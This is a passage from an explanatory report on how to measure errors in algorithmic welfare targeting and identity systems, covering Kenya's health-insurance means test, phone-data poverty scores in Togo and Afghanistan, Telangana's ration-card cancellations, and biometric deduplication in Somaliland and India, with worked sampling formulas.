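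Reviews do not fill this gap. Florence Atieno, who lives in the poor Nairobi neighbourhood of Huruma, struggled to pay her premium while pregnant and appealed through SHA's automated line, which rejected her without giving a reason.

The means test was still in use in late November 2026, when allAfrica published a guide to the system. By SHA's count, 4.78 million of its 16.8 million principal members were contributing in March. Employers deduct the premiums of salaried members, so informal households may make up only a small part of that figure. However, people stop paying for many reasons, so the figure does not measure how many of them SHA has overcharged.

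A new reference measurement does not have to be very large. To estimate an exclusion error rate of around 39% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, SHA would need about 370 households that qualify for the low premium. If 40% of households qualify, SHA would need a random sample of about 900. Surveyors normally interview several neighbours in each place to save on travel, and since neighbours tend to resemble each other, the sample might have to be twice as large. Estimating the rate this precisely for each of Kenya's 47 counties would take far more interviews.

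For comparison, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poverty Mapping*, put the cost of an annual Demographic and Health Survey, which is much broader, at $1.5 million to $2 million per country. SHA already has staff in the field for a month of door-to-door visits that began on 16 November 2026, but allAfrica reported that the visits are meant to register members, check contribution records and arrange payments. Detailed consumption interviews at a random sample of homes would let SHA calculate its current error rates.

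### Scores from phone records in Togo

When Togo went into lockdown in March 2020, it had no household data it could use to identify the poor. More than half of its 8 million people live below the international poverty line, and the lockdown left many people in informal jobs without work. The government set up Novissi, a programme that sent emergency cash to people's phones. After a first round in and around the capital, Lomé, the government wanted to reach 60,000 of the country's poorest people.

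*Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (Soman, Aiken and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government first used satellite images to find the poorest districts, then ranked people in those districts by their phone records. The records list the time and length of each call, the tower that carried it and each purchase of airtime, but not what anyone said. The method needs a survey for the same reason Kenya's formula does. Researchers linked survey measurements of people's poverty to their phone records, and an algorithm looked for patterns of phone use that distinguish richer from poorer subscribers. It could then score subscribers nobody had interviewed.

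Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) evaluated the programme in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They found that the phone scores reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with the geographic methods the government had considered. The phone scores produced 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than methods that need a full register of households, which Togo did not have. The researchers call their approach "far from perfect".

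Soman and colleagues also examined whom to interview. In simulations with a 2018 survey of 4,595 Togolese households, they tried selecting the people the algorithm was least certain about, or selecting more people from the regions where it performed worst. Neither method improved on a plain random sample. This helps oversight, because an agency also needs a random sample to estimate its error rates.

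### Finding the ultra-poor in Afghanistan

Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2020), in *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, tested phone scores against a different ground truth, an Afghan anti-poverty programme's classification of some households in 80 poor villages as "ultra-poor". Villagers first ranked their neighbours by wealth, and officials then visited the poorest and checked whether they met at least three of six criteria, such as having no adult man who earned an income. The researchers obtained phone records for 535 of the surveyed households and calculated 797 indicators from each household's calls, texts and top-ups.

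The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen ultra-poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen household that is not ultra-poor. A coin toss would score 0.50. Phone records scored 0.68, a survey of consumption 0.71 and an index of household assets 0.73. Combining all three raised the score to 0.78, because the methods tended to make mistakes about different households.

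Despite these scores, each method missed more than half of the ultra-poor, the 27% of the 535 households that neighbours and officials considered the poorest. When each method selected the 27% it ranked poorest, phone records found 42% of the ultra-poor, consumption 45% and assets 49%. Kenya's formula is judged against consumption, which researchers here measured directly rather than predicted, and it still missed 55% of the ultra-poor. Assets and consumption did not agree well with each other either, with a correlation of 0.37 among all the surveyed households. An exclusion error rate therefore depends heavily on which definition of poverty the tester chooses.

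### People missing from the phone data

All 535 households had a phone on one company's network. In the full Afghan survey, 72% of ultra-poor households owned a phone, compared with 88% of other households. A programme that considers only phone owners therefore excludes 28 of every 100 ultra-poor households before any scoring. If the algorithm then identifies 42% of the remaining 72, the programme reaches about 30 of the original 100. People who use another network or share a relative's phone may also be missed, or be scored on someone else's calls.

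A test on phone owners cannot detect these exclusions, so Aiken and colleagues added the households without phones and ran it again. The AUC stayed at 0.68 when they ranked those households first, but the method was barely better than choosing at random when they ranked them last. Ranking them first worked because having no phone was a sign of poverty in these villages. It would work less well where many better-off people lack a phone, or where people can hide one to qualify.

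*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared four countries and again covered only phone users. The correlation between predicted and actual assets was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. Consumption was harder to predict, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.54, and food security was harder still, at 0.04 to 0.17. For income, the correlations were between −0.01 and 0.03, so the phone records contained practically no information about it and an agency could not use them to set premiums based on income.

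Accuracy also depended on how varied the population was. In the two countries with national samples, Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlations for assets fell to between 0.32 and 0.37 among rural people only. A correlation of 0.37 means that the predictions account for about 14% of the variation in assets. Much of the national accuracy evidently came from distinguishing urban from rural people, which is of little help in a program like Novissi's second round, which was already limited to poor districts.

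The predictions improved quickly as the number of people interviewed rose to about 1,000 to 2,000, and slowly after that. The survey therefore has a modest cost, but a government has to pay it in each country.

### Whether the scores beat the alternatives

Critics of proxy means tests can cite high error rates in many countries. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites average error rates across nine African countries of about 72% for exclusion and 37% for inclusion. The 37% must be a share of the households the formula accepts. If it were a share of the non-poor, the formula would accept 37% of them and only 28% of the poor, which would be worse than random selection. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for the Australian government's aid agency that found exclusion error rates of 44% to 71% in four countries. More flexible machine-learning methods often improve accuracy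 only modestly.

Some of this error comes from how programmes use the scores. Because predictions bunch around the average, few fall below a low poverty line. Assuming a bell curve, a formula with the rural Kenyan R-squared would place only about 11% of households below a line that 20% are actually under. If the programme instead accepted the 20% of households with the lowest scores, it would miss fewer poor households but accept more that are not poor. A 72% exclusion error rate under a fixed line and a 39% rate for the poorest two-fifths therefore measure different things, and the gap between them does not show that Kenya's formula is unusually good.

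Defenders reply that a government without income records has to choose between imperfect methods. Before SHA, Kenya asked county officials, health volunteers and village elders to list poor households for free insurance. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024) found that chiefs, ward representatives and members of parliament influenced the lists, sometimes to reward supporters. Some counties used a proxy means test and others relied on local knowledge alone. The brief recommends a standard electronic test with community checks.

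The wider evidence does not settle whether proxy means tests or community rankings are more accurate. Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues cite a 2004 review of 8 proxy means tests and 14 community-based programmes that found little difference between them. They estimate that screening a household costs $4.00 with a proxy means test and $2.20 with a community ranking. Screening by phone records costs almost nothing, unless staff have to visit people to ask for their consent. Using the proxy means test for the whole Afghan programme would have taken about 4% of the budget. The case for phone scores is therefore strongest in an emergency like Togo's, where the government had weeks to act and could not send interviewers to people's homes.

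That case does not apply to Kenyan health insurance. Novissi needed only to identify the poorest people, so an error mattered only if it moved someone across the cut-off. SHA charges a percentage of the predicted amount, so every error above the minimum charge changes somebody's bill. The arithmetic of regression implies that a formula can rank households reasonably well and still charge most of the poorest the wrong amount. SHA's appeal to Colombia and Indonesia is therefore weak, because by its own description those countries use the tests to identify vulnerable people for support.

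Lighthouse Reports did not compare the formula with other ways of setting premiums, so its audit cannot show that Kenya would do better without the formula. A researcher could make that comparison with the 2021 survey by calculating 2.75% of each household's measured consumption, subject to the minimum, and checking whether the formula's premium or a flat KSh 500 is closer to that amount. The poorest fifth would be the first group to check. The journalists have published their code.

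## Revisiting people whose benefits were cancelled

When an agency cancels benefits, it usually keeps a list of the people it removed. Re-verification means visiting those people to find out whether they qualified after all. This can be easier than interviewing a Kenyan household to work out what it consumes. If the agency cancelled a benefit because it believed the family had a car, the visitor mainly needs to find out whether they have one.

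In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered a large-scale re-verification after the state of Telangana had cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards, which entitle poor families to grain at a fraction of the market price. Journalists calculated from the early results that at least 7.5% of the cancellations were wrong, while the state had claimed an error rate of less than 5%. The two percentages are shares of different totals, and neither reliably estimates how many of the 1.9 million families should have kept their cards.

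### How software links a family to a car

Telangana refuses ration cards to families that own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, have a member with a regular job, or have an annual income above 150,000 rupees in the countryside or 200,000 rupees in towns. The state checks these conditions with Samagra Vedika, a record matching system from Posidex Technologies. The system links people's entries in as many as 30 government databases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024). A person's name may be spelled differently in each database, so the software has to estimate which entries belong to the same person.

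Amnesty International (2024) tried to audit the software but could not get access to it. Its report describes how such programs generally work. They first clean the data and sort the records into blocks, for example by district. Telangana had more than 380 million records, and comparing each one with every other would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons. Comparing only records within the same block makes the job feasible, but the software then misses any match between records in different blocks.

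Within a block, the software compares pairs of records and gives each pair a similarity score. A presentation by the state suggests that Samagra Vedika uses names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the two records as one person's, then groups the matched records into a profile. A single wrong match can do extra damage at this stage, because if the software adds a car owner's record to a rickshaw puller's profile, it may also add that owner's house and shop.

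Suppose the score gives up to 50 points for the name, 30 for the address and 20 for the date of birth. A ration card in the name of Syed Ali and a car registered to Syed Hyder Ali might get 40 points for their similar names and 27 for addresses in the same part of Hyderabad. One database lacks a date of birth, so the software adds a neutral 10 points, for a total of 77. The software would then treat Syed Ali as the car's owner if the threshold were 75, but not if it were 90.

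The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 such pairs, of which 100 really do refer to one person.

| Threshold | Correct matches found | Correct matches missed | Wrong matches made | Share of all matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 98 | 2 | 90 | 48% |
| 75 | 90 | 10 | 18 | 17% |
| 90 | 65 | 35 | 2 | 3% |

A family without a car can lose its grain because of a wrong match (an exclusion error), and a family with a car can keep its card because of a missed match (an inclusion error). Telangana has said both that its software "never misses the right match" and that it produces the "least number of false positives", but no threshold could achieve both with scores like those in the table.

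Amnesty International argues that governments have a financial reason to set the threshold low, because they need to find enough ineligible people to justify the cost of the software. In its presentation to the World Bank, the state put savings first and mentioned false accusations of fraud only much later. This gives the argument some support, but the state has not disclosed its threshold, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table its system resembles.

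### Bismillah Bee's ration card

The two names in the example are real. Syed Ali pulled a rickshaw in Hyderabad and was married to Bismillah Bee, who peels garlic for a local business and lives with 12 relatives in a three-room house. The state cancelled her ration card in 2016, the year it first tried the software in its food programme. She applied for a new card and waited more than four years for a decision. Officials rejected the application in 2021, when her husband was dying of mouth cancer, because the software had wrongly matched him to Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car.

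Nobody visited Bee's home, and officials could disagree with the software only if they gave reasons and evidence. Poland's job centres made the same one-sided demand of counsellors who wanted to change a profile. Officials in several Indian states told The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, that they followed the algorithm because "people lie and hide their wealth". An official who believes this will treat a family's denial that it owns a car as further evidence of lying.

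With help from the charity ASEEM, Bee obtained the car's registration number and found its real owner. The officials accepted that the software had made a mistake but still refused her, saying that her family's income was over the limit, which the journalists say was untrue. The vehicle register had cleared up the mistake about the car, but Bee, much like Peris Nduta in Nairobi, had no record to disprove the claim about her family's income.

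### The Supreme Court's order

S. Q. Masood, an activist with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in Telangana's High Court, which dismissed his petition because the state had lifted its pandemic lockdown. He appealed to the Supreme Court, where the state's lawyer said a "system check" had identified the bogus cards. Justice B. R. Gavai objected that this meant a computer was deciding, with "no human intervention", according to The Siasat Daily's *Supreme Court expresses displeasure over Telangana govt’s cancelling 19 lakh ration cards*. Justice L. Nageswara Rao said the state had 17 possible grounds for cancelling a card and asked whether it had told families which one applied to them. In the court's view, the state had to verify before cancelling (Chowdhury, 2022, *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*).

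In a short order in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India told the state to carry out a field verification of all the cards it had cancelled under the central government's 2016 directives. The state also had to consider cardholders' complaints without delay and explain what checks it had made before cancelling the cards. The order gives the number of cards as 1.9 million, although Deccan Herald reported 2.1 million from the same hearing.

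The public results cover only families that applied for verification. The state received 491,899 applications and had processed 205,734 by July 2022. It approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. Each approval was for a card, and a card in Telangana covers about three people on average, so the number of people affected was probably closer to 48,000 than to the "over 15,000" that The Reporters' Collective describes as wrongly denied food.

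The order also left out families that had never had a card. Telangana rejected 142,086 new applications between 2014 and 2019. Maher Bee applied in 2018, and officials turned her down in 2021 for "possessing a four-wheeler". Her husband has a leg paralysed by polio and cannot drive. She had to bring her own case to the High Court, which found in November 2023 that she was eligible for a card whenever the state next issued them.

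### What the 7.5% leaves out

The state had processed applications for about 11% of the 1.9 million cancelled cards. If every decision on those applications was right, at least 15,471 cancellations were wrong and at least 190,263 were correct. The overall error rate depends on what one assumes about the remaining cards, which number about 1.7 million.

| Assumption about the cards not yet checked | Wrong cancellations | Share of 1.9 million |
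|---|---|---|
| None was a wrong cancellation | 15,471 | 0.8% |
| Waiting applicants resemble those processed, and no one who did not apply qualified | about 37,000 | 1.9% |
| All resemble the processed applications | about 143,000 | 7.5% |
| As above, but families that did not apply qualified twice as often | about 249,000 | 13.1% |
| All were wrong cancellations | about 1,710,000 | 90.0% |

The first and last rows are implausible, but the data alone do not rule them out. The 7.5% figure assumes that families that applied were typical of those that did not. People who know they have a car have little reason to apply, which would make the error rate higher among applicants than among the rest. But the poorest families may never have heard about the verification, or may not have been able to afford to lose a day's wages to apply, which would make the rate among applicants lower. The journalists'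 "at least 7.5 percent" accounts only for the second possibility.

The delay also makes it harder to judge the original cancellation, because a family's circumstances can change. A family that owned a car in 2016 and sold it in 2020 would have qualified in 2022, so the state could approve its application even though the cancellation was correct. If the state wrongly cancelled a family's card in 2016 and a son found a government job in 2021, the visitor would find that the family does not qualify and count the cancellation as correct. These two errors might offset each other, but nobody has shown that they do.

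The 7.5% is not the software's error rate, because some of the cancellations had other causes. The journalists' figure of 1.86 million cancellations covers 2014 to 2019, and the state introduced Samagra Vedika in the food programme only in 2016, as a pilot. The 7.5% is also not an exclusion error rate, which would be a share of all the families that qualify, including the millions that kept their cards.

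### The state's accuracy claims

Telangana said its software linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of all cases and that it had corrected most of these errors. If "all cases" means every family the software checked, this could be true even if a large share of the cancellations were wrong. The state had about 9 million ration cards. Wrong links for 5% of them would affect 450,000 families, and if the state had cancelled all their cards, they would make up 24% of the 1.9 million cancellations. The journalists' 7.5% therefore does not contradict the official figure.

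In a 2019 speech reported by HuffPost India (2020), Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, said that he could assemble a person's entire digital footprint with about 96% accuracy. If that means that 4% of profiles contain a mistake, about 1.2 million of the state's 30 million residents have a faulty one. In January 2024 he told South First, in *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), that the algorithm was up to 95% efficient at filtering out spurious applications, compared with 84% before. This appears to be the share of spurious applications that it catches, so a system that rejected everybody would score 100%.

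Ranjan also said the journalists had highlighted a single case of a genuine applicant losing out. By then the state had approved 15,471 applications from families whose cards it had cancelled.

The error rate was far higher in another state, Haryana. The Reporters' Collective says Haryana's chief minister admitted that 44,050 (70%) of the 63,353 pensioners removed through the state's Family ID database were eligible. The database had listed a 102-year-old man as dead, and he staged a wedding procession in September 2022 to show that he was alive. Haryana's figure concerns a different benefit and different software, so it cannot substitute for Telangana's missing data, but it is a reason not to assume that 7.5% is typical of such systems.

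### No final count

More than four years after the order, no complete result has appeared. Masood told South First in January 2024 that, according to the state's submission to the Supreme Court, one million people had reapplied after losing their cards. He took this as proof that the technology had failed, but a new application shows only that a family wants a card. The state had rejected more than nine in ten of the first 205,734.

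Telangana began approving new ration cards in large numbers in 2025. The state had 8,995,282 cards in December 2023, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana*, and 10,542,188 by July 2026, according to its *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet*. Some of the additional 1.5 million cards may have gone to families that had lost theirs, but the totals do not separate these families from first-time recipients. In July 2026, ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, were still asking the state to carry out the court's instructions on field verification and restore the benefits of people it had wrongly removed, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026).

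### A random sample of cancelled cards

The court had good reason to order a visit for every card, because each wrongly removed family needed its own card back. But the state could have estimated the error rate by visiting about 2,700 families chosen at random from the full list of cancelled cards, including families that had not applied. Researchers had already done much the same with deleted ration cards in the state of Jharkhand.

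The number comes from a standard formula. Let *p* be the true share of wrong cancellations. Record each visit as 1 if the cancellation was wrong and 0 if it was right. A single visit then has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* visits to randomly chosen families has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. In about 95% of samples, this average falls within 1.96 standard deviations of the true share. The margin of error *E* is therefore

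*E* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*E*²

With *p* at 0.075 and *E* at 0.01, *n* is 3.84 × 0.0694/0.0001, or about 2,670 visits. A true rate of 7.5% would usually produce an estimate between 6.5% and 8.5%. If the true rate were instead 20%, the same number of visits would give a margin of 1.5 percentage points.

The total number of cancelled cards barely affects the required sample size: accounting for a finite total of 1.9 million reduces it by about four visits. How the families are chosen matters a great deal. If the 205,734 processed applications had been a random sample, they would have given a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. They were not random, so their large number makes the 7.5% look more exact than it is.

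As in the Kenyan survey, visiting several neighbours in one place would save on travel but require a larger sample. The agency also has to keep looking for the families it drew, because the sample is no longer random if visitors replace a family that is not at home with the one next door.

### Sampling each reason separately

Most of the errors behind an overall rate of 7.5% might come from one kind of match. The state can check this by grouping the cancelled cards by reason for cancellation and drawing a random sample from each group, a method called stratified sampling. The groups in this example are invented.

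| Reason for cancellation | Cancelled cards | Visits | Found wrong | Error rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car or property | 380,000 (20%) | 900 | 180 | 20% | 2.6 points |
| Duplicate card | 1,140,000 (60%) | 900 | 27 | 3% | 1.1 points |
| Job or business | 380,000 (20%) | 900 | 63 | 7% | 1.7 points |

Visitors found 270 wrong cancellations in 2,700 visits, but this 10% overstates the overall error rate because cards cancelled over a car or property make up a third of the visits and only a fifth of the cancellations. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of cancellations gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.6 × 3% + 0.2 × 7% = 7.2%. The margin of error is 0.9 points, slightly smaller than the 1.0 points that 2,700 visits would give without grouping.

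The main benefit is that the state learns where to act. In this example, it should stop cancelling cards over cars and property until it has improved the matching, and restore or recheck the 380,000 cards it cancelled for that reason. It can do this only if it recorded the reason for each cancellation. Justice Rao also wanted families to know that reason.

Visitors may find no errors in a small group, but its true error rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random visits is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 300 visits without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would be 19,000 families among 1.9 million cancelled cards. After 30 visits without an error, it could be about 10%.

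Ranjan has said that departments tested Samagra Vedika on samples of different sizes in various places and found "very high levels of accuracy". Nobody can work out from those tests how high the error rate could be without knowing how many visits the departments made, how they chose the families and how many errors they found.

### Correcting for visitors' mistakes

These calculations assume that visitors always reach the right conclusion, but they will sometimes be wrong. A family might park its car at a relative's house, or a visitor might mistake a neighbour's car for the family's own. Two numbers measure visitors' accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of wrong cancellations that visitors recognise as wrong, and specificity is the share of correct cancellations that they confirm as correct.

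Suppose visitors have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and report that 10% of the cancellations were wrong. Their reports combine the wrong cancellations they caught with the correct ones they misjudged:

reported share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Rearranging this gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect screening tests:

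*p* = (reported share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here *p* is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%. Out of 1,000 cancellations, about 59 were wrong, and the visitors recognised 53 of them. They also misjudged 47 of the 941 correct cancellations as wrong, so nearly half of the 100 errors they reported were not errors. When wrongful cancellations are rare, even careful visitors check so many correct ones that a low rate of misjudgement produces many false reports.

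The correction can raise or lower the rate. With the same visitors, Telangana's 7.5% would fall to about 3.0%. But officials who are reluctant to overrule the software would miss many wrong cancellations and rarely restore a card by mistake. If their sensitivity were 0.50 and their specificity 0.99, the corrected rate would be about 13.3%. Bee's experience suggests that reluctance is the more likely problem, though nobody has measured it. Both corrected rates would cover only the families that applied.

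To estimate sensitivity and specificity, a more experienced team could repeat many of the visits, with more time and better documents, and treat its own conclusions as the truth. If this team examines 200 correct cancellations and finds that the ordinary visitors confirmed 190, the estimated specificity is 0.95, plus or minus 0.03. If the real value is 0.92, the corrected error rate in the example falls from 5.9% to 2.4%, and if it is 0.98, the rate rises to 9.1%. This uncertainty is larger than the sampling error from 2,700 visits, so an agency may learn more by checking its visitors' accuracy than by sending them to more homes.

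### Families nobody can find

In 2022, Telangana's visitors were looking for families whose cards the state might have cancelled six years earlier. Suppose visitors check a random sample of 2,700 cancelled cards and cannot trace 540 of the families. Among the 2,160 families they find, 162 cancellations were wrong, or 7.5%. The rate for the whole sample would be 6% if none of the missing families had qualified and 26% if all of them had.

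More persistent searching would narrow this range, whereas adding replacement families would only bring the number of completed visits back to 2,700. If the sample had 1,000 cards and only 50 families could not be traced, the same 7.5% among those found would put the rate for the whole sample between about 7% and 12%. The margin of sampling error would rise to 1.7 points, but the total uncertainty would be much smaller.

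When visitors cannot find a family, the reason may be connected with the decision to cancel its card. The cancellation may have been correct if the family left the state before 2016, but wrong if it moved to look for work after losing its grain. Neighbours, landlords and the phone numbers on the old card can help visitors find out when the family left and where it went.

Dropping dead cardholders from the sample would leave out any widow who qualified, lost her grain and died before anyone came to check. Telangana issues each card to the oldest woman in the family, so her death does not necessarily end the family's entitlement. If she lived alone, visitors have to establish whether she died before or after the cancellation.

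Visitors should ask about a family's circumstances both now and when its benefits were cancelled. They can look up who owned a car in 2016, and the family may have old rent receipts or school papers, but they often won't be able to establish its income in that year. The agency should then report the case as unresolved and calculate the range by counting it first as a correct cancellation and then as a wrong one, as with the missing families. Counting it only as correct would make the software look more accurate because nobody kept records.

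### Hiding the earlier decision from visitors

A visitor who knows that the state cancelled a family's card because of a car will probably look for a car, and may doubt the family if it denies having one. A visitor who sympathises with poor families may be inclined to believe the denial. One way to reduce this bias is to give visitors a list that mixes cancelled cards with active ones and ask them to record only facts, such as vehicles, jobs, land and sources of income. Someone else can then apply the eligibility rules. This doesn't remove the bias entirely, because the family may still mention that it lost its card.

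The car's registration number is the best evidence of a wrong match, but a visitor who sees it also learns why the state cancelled the card. So the visitor can record the family's names and addresses without it, and a colleague can then compare them with the registered owner's. In Bee's case, this comparison would have exposed the mistake without anyone judging how poor she looked. The check would work best if neither person worked for the department that cancelled the card.

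Including active cards in the visits also lets the agency estimate how many families on the register do not qualify and compare these inclusion errors with its wrong cancellations.

### India's newer cancellations

India's food ministry recently measured one of these errors nationally by surveying 51,303 households that receive free or subsidised grain. It found that 13.2% did not meet their state's criteria, according to Nagaland Post's *Survey finds ineligible beneficiaries in PMGKAY* (2026). The rate was close to 40% in West Bengal, Tripura and Tamil Nadu. The survey covered only households on the register, so it could not detect anyone whom a state had wrongly removed. Its sample was about 19 times as large as the one Telangana would have needed.

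The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution has expanded record matching well beyond Telangana. It compares ration card data with tax, company, vehicle and other databases and refers the people it flags to the states. Its answer to parliament, *Aadhaar Based e-KYC* (2025), says that states should check these cases on the ground before removing anyone, which is the order the Supreme Court wanted in Telangana.

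By July 2026 the ministry had flagged 59.6 million cases and states had removed 23.5 million people, or 39%, according to Kashmir Life's *Over 43,000 Ineligible Ration Card Beneficiaries Removed in Jammu Kashmir, Parliament Informed*. In an earlier answer reported by Deccan Herald, the figures were 85.1 million flagged and 21.2 million removed, or 25%. The share may have risen because the matching became more accurate, states visited more homes or states removed people more readily. The 36.1 million cases remaining in July 2026 may include both people cleared after a visit and people not yet visited.

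In September 2026 the central government announced that it would disable another 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October and give holders three months to prove their eligibility and reactivate them, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). A count of reactivated cards would miss families that qualify but do not come forward, as the count of applications did in Telangana. Visits to a random sample of households whose cards remain disabled would include these families. The visits could also start within months of the decision, when more families would still be at the address on the card.

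## Checking a new identity register for duplicates

Telangana knew which ration cards it had cancelled, so it could send visitors to those families. An electoral commission building a country's first voter register can't do the same for people who managed to register twice, because it has no list of them.

Somaliland, which broke away from Somalia in 1991 and governs itself, had a problem with duplicates in its 2008–09 voter register. Clans urged their members to register several times to increase the clan's numbers and influence, according to Schueller and Walls's *Report by International Observers on the 2016 Voter Registration Process in Somaliland*. The electoral commission had collected fingerprints and photographs to prevent this, but a 2010 review quoted by the University of Notre Dame concluded that possibly 30% of the entries were duplicates and that the biometric systems could not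 identify them. Somaliland used the register for one election and then abandoned it (Africa Research Institute, 2017).

The Somaliland National Electoral Commission's *Pioneering New Ways to Build Reliable Voter Registers Quickly* explains that the commission turned to biometrics again because the country had no documented system for registering citizens. This time it used scans of the iris, the coloured ring of the eye. In 2014 it tested the method by planting duplicates among trial registrations and asking outside researchers to find them.

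### How the software looks for duplicates

Deduplication starts when an operator photographs a person's irises or scans their fingers. Software scores the quality of each image, and the operator retakes it if the score is too low. The software then converts the image into a template, a compact set of numbers that describes the iris or fingerprint, and compares it with every other template on the register. As in Telangana's record matching, the software treats two records as a possible duplicate if their similarity score reaches a threshold.

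Many systems then show a human examiner a candidate list of the records most similar to the new one. In this step, called adjudication, the examiner compares the images, and perhaps the names and ages, and decides whether two records belong to the same person. India's Aadhaar system, which has issued more than a billion identity numbers, adds further checks. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, the authority (UIDAI) first compares personal details and then searches fingerprints and irises with software from three vendors. If one vendor's system finds a duplicate, another checks it, and a person reviews the case before UIDAI rejects the applicant.

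A false match can make the agency refuse someone who has never registered, which is an exclusion error. A missed duplicate gives one person two entries, which is an inclusion error. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but lets more duplicates through.

### Half a trillion pairs

Authentication compares a person with one stored record, so each check can produce at most one false match, whereas deduplication compares every record with every other record. A register of *N* records contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 500 billion for a million records. Software that wrongly matches only one in a billion pairs of different people would still produce about 500 false matches.

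Doubling the size of a register roughly quadruples the number of pairs of records. Nigeria has used biometric matching to clean a roll of 103.4 million voters before its 2027 elections (Macdonald, 2026, *Nigeria's ABIS cleans electoral roll as PVC collection begins*). The table applies the same invented error rate to registers of different sizes.

| Register | Records | Pairs | False pairs at one in a billion |
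|---|---|---|---|
| Somaliland trial, 2014 | 1,062 | 563,391 | 0.0006 |
| Somaliland voter register, 2016 | 873,331 | 381 billion | 381 |
| Nigerian voter roll, 2026 | 103.4 million | 5.3 quadrillion | 5.3 million |

At this rate, an honest person joining a register the size of Nigeria's would have about a 10% chance of a false match. Large systems therefore need a much lower error rate, which they can get by requiring a match on more than one trait. If fingerprints and irises each wrongly match one pair of people in a million, and their errors are unrelated, only one pair in a trillion will wrongly match on both. But a real duplicate also has to match on both, so if each trait misses 1% of duplicates, the combination misses about 2%.

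India's false match rate was very low. *Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems*, a set of slides by Nadhamuni, UIDAI's head of technology, reports 2,309 false matches when UIDAI searched for 4 million people among 84 million records. That is 0.057% of the people, or roughly one false match in every 150 billion comparisons. But if the threshold stays the same, each applicant's risk of a false match grows in proportion to the register, and would reach about 0.8% at 1.2 billion records.

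By March 2019, UIDAI had issued 8.9 million numbers through manual deduplication, in which staff step in after the vendors' software rejects someone's biometric data. That was also about 0.8% of the people it had enrolled with biometrics. The match with the calculation is partly a coincidence, because most people joined when the register was smaller and poor images may account for some of the rejections. The auditors took the manual cases as a sign of flaws in the vendors' systems, but some of the rejections were probably unavoidable in a register of that size. Those people would have had no number if staff had not been there to overrule the software.

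### Why missed duplicates stay hidden

A false match is usually noticed, because an examiner sees the pair or the refused person complains. A missed duplicate is harder to notice, because the two entries look like any others and the person who holds both has no reason to report them. An agency with an older register could look for people who appear once there and twice in the new one. It could also compare its total with a census, but full results from Somalia's two censuses under Siad Barre, who ruled from 1969 to 1991, were never published.

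India's auditors found that duplicate Aadhaar numbers went undetected unless someone reported them to UIDAI. Residents reported 5,388 cases of multiple numbers to UIDAI's Bengaluru office in five years, but UIDAI could not give the auditors figures for its other offices. Residents who report a second number probably received it by accident, so even complete figures would be a poor measure of fraud.

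UIDAI had cancelled nearly 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019. That is hard to reconcile with UIDAI (2012), which stated that its system missed only 0.035% of the duplicates submitted to it. If the 475,000 were the 0.035% that got through, people would have made about 1.36 billion attempts to enrol twice, more than the total number of Aadhaar numbers. Either the real miss rate was much higher than 0.035%, or most of these duplicates came from groups outside the test. One such group is children under five, who had received about 115 million numbers without biometrics by March 2019. UIDAI also told the auditors that people with poor biometrics could end up with more than one number.

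An agency can estimate how many duplicates it has missed by running a second system on the same records. Suppose system A finds 900 duplicates, system B finds 800, and 760 are on both lists. B found 84% of A's duplicates. If it also found 84% of all duplicates, there are about 947 in total. Together, the two systems found 940 different duplicates, so about seven remain undetected.

This assumes that the systems fail on different records. If both fail on the same blurred images, as is likely, the estimate will be too low. India is well placed to make such comparisons because it already runs three systems. Burt (2026) reports in *Open-source-based Bharat ABIS shows potential for national-scale deduplication* that UIDAI researchers have also tested an open-source-based system on 220 million Aadhaar identities and compared it with commercial products.

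### The Somaliland trial

A more direct method is to place known duplicates among the real cases, without telling the examiners which they are, and count how many the examiners find. Test cases with known answers that are hidden among real ones in this way are called seeded cases.

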